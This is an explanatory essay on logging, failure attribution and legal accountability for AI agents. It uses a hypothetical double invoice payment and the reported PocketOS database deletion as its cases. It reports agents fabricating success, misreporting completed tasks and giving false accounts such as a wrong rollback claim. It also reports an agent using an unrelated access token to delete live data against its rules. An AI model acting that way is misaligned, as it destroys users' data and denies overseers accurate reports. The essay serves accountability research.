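| Inclusion | A certified snapshot or log proof shows that the decision reached permanent storage |

The kernel may sign a receipt just before its database fails to save the change. The finance manager could then hold a correctly signed receipt for a withdrawal that never took effect. Only evidence at the inclusion level would rule this out.

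The replay level depends on what the company keeps. If it deletes old proposals to save space, the kernel can still reject repeats of them, but nobody can reproduce the original decisions.

### A working log for personal computers

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers, where no outside provider keeps a log. Zhang also built a program called PunkGo to keep one. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which handles it as follows:

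1. It checks whether the agent may perform this kind of action on this target. If a rule requires human approval, it logs the request and waits.
2. It reserves the action's cost from a budget that limits how much the agent can do.
3. It adds the action to a Merkle-tree log.
4. It returns a receipt with the entry's position and fingerprint.

If a person approves a waiting action, PunkGo checks the agent's permissions again, because they may have changed in the meantime.

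On a desktop computer, logging took a median of 0.7 milliseconds for read-only actions and about 1.3 milliseconds for others. PunkGo handled roughly 400 actions a second, which is ample for one person's agents. Producing a proof from a log of 10,000 entries took 19 milliseconds. Zhang tried 100,000 entries but found the test impractical because the software reloads the tree's stored fingerprints for every new entry.

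Zhang then tried to defeat the protections by changing one entry directly in the database, but that entry's proof failed. In a second test, an independent program verified all ten proofs. In a third, an agent attempted 20 actions, five of them forbidden, and the log contained the 15 permitted ones.

The log omits refused actions by design, but this hides evidence an investigator would want. If the invoice agent tried five times to change a supplier's bank details before finding a permitted route, the log would contain only the successful attempt. Zhang suggests recording refusals as an option.

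PunkGo has two larger limits. It does not carry out the actions, so its log contains only what each agent claims to have done. An agent can report the fingerprint of an output file that does not exist, and PunkGo will accept it if the format is right. Anyone with full control of the computer can also stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the tree. Detecting that would require a copy of the root held elsewhere. PunkGo can export signed roots for this purpose but does not yet publish them.

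### What an intact log leaves out

Tamper evidence protects only the entries that reached the log. If the sub-agent makes a payment through a web portal that the log does not cover, the payment will be missing from the log, but every fingerprint will still match. Mih and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for records filed with an outside registry. Filing proves that a signed claim existed at a certain time, but not that the claim is true, that no action is missing, or that nobody has filed a contradictory record elsewhere.

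The best check for missing entries is a record that someone else keeps for their own reasons. If the bank statement shows two payments and the agent's log shows one, the log is incomplete, even if all its fingerprints match.

An intact log also cannot establish why the model acted. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed an approval from proof that the person intended the result. The finance manager's signature on "pay the invoices" is evidence that her key authorised the task, but not that she wanted the supplier paid twice. The model chose the steps between her approval and the payment, and no signature can record how it chose them. Stronger cryptography would not help, but the company could ask her to approve each consequential payment, or use software to prove that an action falls within the original instruction.

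If the context contains both the manager's request and a supplier's misleading email, even a full copy of it doesn't establish which one led to the action. Rerunning the step many times with one of them removed, as Chu did with false permissions, gives some evidence.

### Asking the agent to explain

If the auditor asked the agent why it paid twice, the answer would be weak evidence, because the model writes it from the context it has at that point. If compaction has removed the instruction to wait, the agent cannot tell the auditor that it ignored it. The model also has no memory of the computation behind an earlier call, so it has to infer a reason from the text, much as the auditor would.

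The agent may also be unaware of its mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never detected its first mistake. A few agents fabricated success, for example by inventing a result they should have computed. Most of Li's agents similarly reported a task as completed after duplicating an action.

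Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards. But this earlier reasoning can still leave out things that influenced what the model did.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete log, someone has to find which of hundreds of steps led to the double payment. Researchers call this failure attribution and have tested whether a language model can do it by reading the log.

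The 2025 benchmark Who&When was an early test. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems using GPT-4o, each labeled with the decisive error. Models chose the faulty step almost at random. But the logs contained only what the agents had written, not the inputs they had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that in at least 21% of the cases nobody could reliably identify the cause from such a log.

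TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete logs. Its developers removed parts of the logs to see how much each part helped an agent looking for the cause of each failure.

| What the investigating agent could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| The full log | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
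| Neither | 54% | 17% |

This is direct evidence for recording the context. Without it, an investigator may find an agent's wrong statement but miss that another agent had supplied the wrong information. Even with the full log, the investigating agent picked the right step only 30% of the time, or 33% when it could rerun parts of the task. It was also given the correct answer to each task, and without those answers its score on the full log fell to 26%. The models tested included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old.

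Newer models still often fail to find the first mistake in a long run. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in long runs and asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find it. The best score was 27% for software engineering and 32% for computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The human annotators agreed with one another fairly well, so most runs did have an identifiable first mistake. Scout, a small model the researchers trained on these labels, did better than all six, including on scientific tasks of a kind it had not seen in training.

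#### High scores that do not show understanding

A model trained on labelled failures can also learn to detect traces of how the examples were made instead of the errors themselves. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This establishes the cause much more firmly than a person's later opinion, but the insertion can leave such traces.

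Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that a text-game agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in all but one of 311 runs. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time without using the content of that reasoning, while GPT-4.1, which read the runs, scored 59%.

Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of models without this training fell by at most 9. The trained models had learned to detect where the text stopped. Scout's training data came from natural mistakes, so it should be less exposed to this problem, but Xu and Gao did not test it.

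They found other flaws in two more benchmarks. On AFTraj, a simple program that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50%. The program beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but found only 20% of natural ones, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1. In Aegis, the task is to identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. Under its lenient scoring, blaming every agent did about as well as GPT-4.1. When only the exact set of agents counted, blaming every agent was right 1.5% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1.

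A model can answer poorly even when it has the information. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trained a simple classifier to read the internal activity of a small Qwen model. The classifier located the faulty step in 48% of one set of runs, while the best prompt got the same model to identify it in 14%. But a similar classifier in Xu and Gao's tests scored 78% on inserted errors and 31% on natural ones, so the method's accuracy may also depend on whether researchers inserted the errors.

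#### When there is no single faulty step

A benchmark needs a correct answer, but many failures have several causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the near-random results on Who&When to the benchmark's assumption that each failure has a single cause, rather than to weak models. In the invoice run, a crash, a missing idempotency key and an incomplete summary could all have been necessary for the double payment.

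Some failures have no faulty action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked for the earliest change after which an agent could no longer complete its task. Most of the failures it examined had no such change, because the agent had left something undone.

The choice of step can also depend on what one thinks each agent's duties were. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Chen and colleagues label the checker's step as decisive, because the run could still have recovered until then. Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake, which would be the invention. Both labels are reasonable, but they point to different agents. An auditor can use a failure attribution tool to decide where to look first, but its answer is not a finding of fault.

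### Privacy, storage and unread logs

A log with all seven fields would contain suppliers' bank details, private emails and perhaps the credentials used for each payment. That makes it valuable to a thief and intrusive for the people it mentions. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who may read the log and for what purpose, and setting a deletion date.

Deletion conflicts with a log that nobody may change. Zhang proposes encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying that key when the person has a right to erasure. The fingerprints cover the encrypted text, so the rest of the log still passes its checks. An auditor could then prove that an entry existed but could no longer read it. PunkGo does not yet include this feature.

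A complete record is easier to store than to search. If an agent takes 200 steps with 100,000 tokens of context each, copies of every context total 20 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes at four bytes per token. Saving only the changes between steps would take far less space. Surapani and colleagues point out that a run with several sub-agents and thousands of documents produces a large web of links, which software may not be able to search fast enough to inform a decision before the next action.

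They suggest keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But a step's importance may become clear only later. Opening a supplier's email is low-risk, but that email may be the source of the false account number. A company that saves space this way should at least keep the original documents its agents read.

Some evidence supports the objection that nobody reads the logs. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 59% of organisations monitored their agents largely through periodic checks. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents can overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene.

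Using a language model to read the record is slow and expensive, and Zhu (2026) adds in *StepFinder* that repetitive entries make the cause harder for the model to find. Zhu's smaller system, which generates no text, took 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model and located faulty steps more accurately on the Who&When benchmark.

People can still use an unread log to settle a dispute months later, but it will not prevent a second payment. Some checks can be automated. A short program that compared the bank statement with the invoice list every night would have found the extra 480 euros by Wednesday morning.

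## Who answers for the outcome when the trail is broken

Once the company has found the extra 480 euros, it will want the money back, an explanation, and some way to stop it happening again. Suppose the crash on Tuesday destroyed the session, and all that remains is the bank's record of two payments made with the company's key. It can then seem that nobody is accountable for the second payment. The argument is:

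1. A forum can hold someone to account for an action only if it can establish what the action was, under whose authority the agent took it, and what information the agent had.
2. A break in continuity, such as a lost instruction or a restored checkpoint, can make these things impossible to establish.
3. An agent can therefore take an action for which no forum can hold anyone to account.

Yue's inbox is a fairly good example of this, since nobody can confirm her explanation without the summary her agent was working from. But people want several different things when they ask who is accountable, and some of those things do not depend on the missing facts.

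### Paying without reconstructing the chain

Courts often decide who pays without establishing exactly how the harm happened. Under strict liability, a party pays for certain kinds of harm no matter how careful it was. Under vicarious liability, one party, usually an employer, pays for a wrong that another committed while working for it. Companies can also assign liability in advance, for example with a contract that makes an account holder answerable for every payment made with its key.

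The invoice company may not need any of these rules, because in most legal systems someone who pays a bill twice by mistake can reclaim the second payment. The supplier would owe the company 480 euros whichever agent sent the request.

A claim may succeed with little reconstruction of what an AI system did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that the airline accepted claims for a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages. The customer had kept a screenshot, and the tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

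A claimant still needs some facts, even under strict liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but does have to show a defect, some damage and a causal link between them. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective. (The directive would not help a company that had lost business data, because it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.)

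The company can therefore hold someone to account for a missing record. An auditor who cannot find out what caused the double payment can still ask who decided to keep the only copy of the session in a container that might fail. That person can explain the decision and face consequences for it, but the company still has no one to hold to account for the payment itself.

This partly weakens the argument, but mostly where money is concerned. The company can get 480 euros back without learning whether the harness sent one request twice, the model asked for a second payment, or the manager's withdrawal of approval never arrived. Each of these problems needs a different fix. It would also be unfair to discipline the manager for approving a payment if nobody can check whether she had already withdrawn her approval.

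Assigning roles in advance also works less well when agents from different organisations interact. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. As an agent moves from the first setting towards the third, its organisation can use fewer of the relevant controls. A company can quickly write down who answers for an internal agent, but it cannot do that for another party's agent on the open internet.

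### Evidence from outside the run

Outside records survive when an agent loses its context, so the claim that a break destroys the evidence is also too strong. The bank can show when it received each request, and the manager's timestamped withdrawal may still be among her sent messages.

These records are better evidence of what happened and who approved it than of what information the agent had. In the invoice run, the model provider is the only outside party that receives the text in the model's context, and it may not keep that text for long. If the harness has lost its copy, the auditor may be able to prove that the manager withdrew her approval at 23:14 and that the bank paid two minutes later, but not whether the withdrawal had reached the agent by then.

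A court can usually decide who pays even when the trail is broken, and outside records often show what the agent did and whether anyone approved it. But if nobody can recover the information the agent was working from, nobody can fully explain why it acted, and any blame will rest partly on guesswork.

### Many contributors and nobody clearly at fault

A complete record would not always solve this, because it may lead to a dozen people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty as the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. In the invoice run, one engineer might have chosen the summary prompt, another might have left out the idempotency key, and a third person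 might have decided that the agent could work overnight. The double payment may have happened only because of all three actions, though none of these people intended it.

Thompson would judge each person by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known, and he does not accept the involvement of others as an excuse in itself. He rejects blaming whoever is in charge, because that ignores what everyone else did, and he rejects blaming the whole group, because that treats the person who objected like the person who insisted. Applying this to an agent run requires a record of people's decisions as well as of the run itself. The company would need to know who chose to go without an idempotency key and whether anyone had warned them.

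Stewart, in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, describes a harder case in which every step passes inspection. A hiring process has three stages, and a rule requires the selection rate for a protected group to be at least 80% of the majority's. Each stage just meets the rule, but the effects multiply:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Over the whole process, members of the group are selected about half as often as the majority. Stewart argues that frameworks which assign responsibility by decision cannot identify who is responsible here, because nobody decided to discriminate. That seems too pessimistic, since somebody put the three stages together and could have measured the overall rate. Stewart's proposals would make that person easier to find. They include declaring in advance which components may delegate to which, and assigning responsibility at each handover.

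The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because that party can predict and control what the machine does. But when a machine learns from experience, he argues, its behaviour can change in ways that nobody could have predicted or controlled well enough to deserve the blame. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face cases in which no one is responsible.

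The usual reply is that people still control where they use such a machine and what it can reach. A dog's owner can be at fault for leaving the gate open without foreseeing a particular bite. Similarly, a company that gives an agent access to its live database cannot claim that deletion was unimaginable. Fortune (2025) had already reported in July 2025 that Replit's coding agent had deleted data from a customer's production database. But this reply only justifies blaming people for careless use. If a careful company suffers a harm it had no reason to expect, there may be nobody to blame, as with some ordinary accidents, and the only question left is who bears the loss.

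The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which someone who had little control gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the human protects the machine. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, after which the operators took much of the blame for failures in complex systems they only partly controlled. The finance manager would be in a similar position if the agent logged in with her account.

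Operators sometimes make serious mistakes, and the idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse them. A fair judgement depends on what the operator could see and stop at the time. A broken trail does the most damage to an individual here, since the manager may have no other way to show that she had told the agent to stop. A contract that assigns responsibility in advance can have the same effect if it names the party with the least control.

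### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could then recover was three months old.

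On Saturday, the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both sides said the restoration took about 30 minutes once Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper.

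None of the accounts gives lost context as a cause of the incident. Everyone agrees on the command, the token and the volume, so the trail is unusually good and the incident is a useful test of how far a good trail can show who is responsible.

| Party | What it contributed | Its public position |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Chose the deletion, searched for a token and used one meant for another purpose | It produced a "confession" when Crane asked why it had acted |
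| PocketOS, the operator | Left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read | Crane did not know what the token could do |
| Cursor, the maker of the tool | Supplied the software that ran the command | None in the coverage that week |
| Anthropic, the model developer | Trained the model that chose the command | None in the coverage that week |
| Railway, the hosting company | Let one API command delete a volume at once, with no way for the customer to undo it | It accepted some faults and fixed them, but Cooper also spoke of a "rogue customer AI" |

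#### Disputes that a better record could settle

Crane and Railway disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to manage domain names. Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can cover a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

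Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works, but he does not say that they limit what it can do there. Even a token for one project might have been able to delete that project's data. A record of the options Crane saw and the one he chose would settle most of the disagreement.

The accounts of the backups also differ. Crane believed that Railway's only recent backups had been on the deleted volume. Later events showed that Railway had copies elsewhere, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

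It is less clear which rules the agent had received. Its confession includes "I violated every principle I was given", which Crane treats as an admission on the record. But the one safety rule the confession quotes in full forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such text does not show the agent understood what it had done. An agent's account can also be wrong. In the Replit case, Fortune reports, the agent told its user that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data. The text that Cursor sent to the model just before the deletion would be much better evidence than the confession.

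A legal commentary on Mondaq lists four failures: a token with too much power, no confirmation before deletion, backups stored with the live data, and no human approval for irreversible commands. It attributes the first three to Railway's system and the last to whoever set up Cursor. Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to run commands without asking, but Cursor's settings would show this. The commentary also wrongly calls the deletion command "unauthenticated". Railway's API ran the command because it carried a valid token.

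The API handled the command as it would one from a person or an ordinary script. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, argues that each agent needs its own account, minimal permissions and audit trail. That would make many actions easier to trace, but it might not have helped here, because an agent that uses someone else's token appears in the host's log as the token's owner, even if it has its own account. As with the confused deputy, the permission was valid, but nobody had asked the agent to use it that way.

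#### Disputes about what each party owed

A log cannot show whether PocketOS was careless to keep the token in a file if it believed the token only managed domain names. It also cannot show how much a customer may expect from Cursor's advertised "Destructive Guardrails", or whether Anthropic should answer for a choice its model made inside another company's product. Crane defers the last question.

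Railway's duty to its customers is just as debatable. When Crane first raised the alarm, Cooper replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about data that another customer lost on 13 April, an employee explains that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the documentation said so. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions from the dashboard. Railway had a reason for this design, since automated scripts relied on commands running immediately. Both sides could agree on every logged event and still disagree about whether a line in the documentation was enough warning, which a judge or a contract would have to settle.

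Railway gave an account of its part and changed its product. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would also have a 48-hour recovery period. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. Neither company was obliged to answer a news organisation, and better logs would not have changed this unless somebody had the standing to demand them.

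### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act gives regulators that standing for some systems. Its rule on record-keeping, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, covers "high-risk" AI systems. These must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
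- monitoring the system after it reaches the market
- monitoring how it operates in use

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Other high-risk systems must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". That might well include an agent's delegation chain and context, but the article does not mention them. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

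These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

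A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Even then, many agents will fall outside the rules. A tool that screens job applicants is usually high-risk, but paying invoices and writing code are not listed uses. Neither the invoice agent nor Cursor at PocketOS would ordinarily need these logs.

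The same regulation gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order a company to explain its system and keep any data the office considers necessary for checking compliance, and it can fine a company that refuses. These powers make the office close to a forum in Bovens's sense. A tool that runs another company's model, as Cursor did, would normally come under national authorities instead.

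### When an agent goes beyond its authority

Agency law has long dealt with people who exceed their instructions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, gives three main ways in which an agent's act can bind the principal:

- *Actual authority.* The agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done.
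- *Apparent authority.* This is the ostensible authority that can survive a revocation, based on what the principal has led the other party to believe.
- *Ratification.* The principal accepts the act afterwards.

If none of these applies, the principal is generally not bound. The other party can usually claim against the agent, because the law treats the agent as having promised that the authority existed. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so the loss has to fall on the principal or the other party.

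In a comment, the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Under that comment, a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences as any other instrument's, even if nobody anticipated it. Suppose the invoice agent orders 500 desks that nobody wanted. If a court treats the software as an instrument, the order is probably the company's own act, and the supplier needs to prove little more than that the order came from the company's system. If the court reasons by analogy with a human agent, the result depends on what the company had led the supplier to believe, and the evidence has to cover that as well.

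Legislation is closer to the first approach but does not fully adopt it. The US federal E-SIGN Act (2000) allows software to form a contract without human review, as long as its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much of the fault was theirs. A good record makes each of these easier to prove or disprove.

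Court decisions on automated systems generally point the same way, though most of the well-known ones concern simpler software than today's agents. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that a software supplier was the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly handed the task of rejecting candidates to its tools. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the tools had discriminated, but it suggests that a supplier can take on some of the responsibility along with the task.

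In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when software made a trade. After a technical failure on a trading platform, one firm's software sold a cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades and argued that they were void because the firm knew they rested on a mistake. Because no person had been involved at the time, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software and up to the moment of the trades. It found that he had not known of any such mistake, and the firm won.

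The court could do this because the software was deterministic and followed rules the programmer had chosen. Nobody wrote a rule telling Cursor's agent to delete a volume when a credential failed to match. If a court had to decide what such an agent was acting on, the programmer's knowledge would help little, and the best evidence would be the context the model received.
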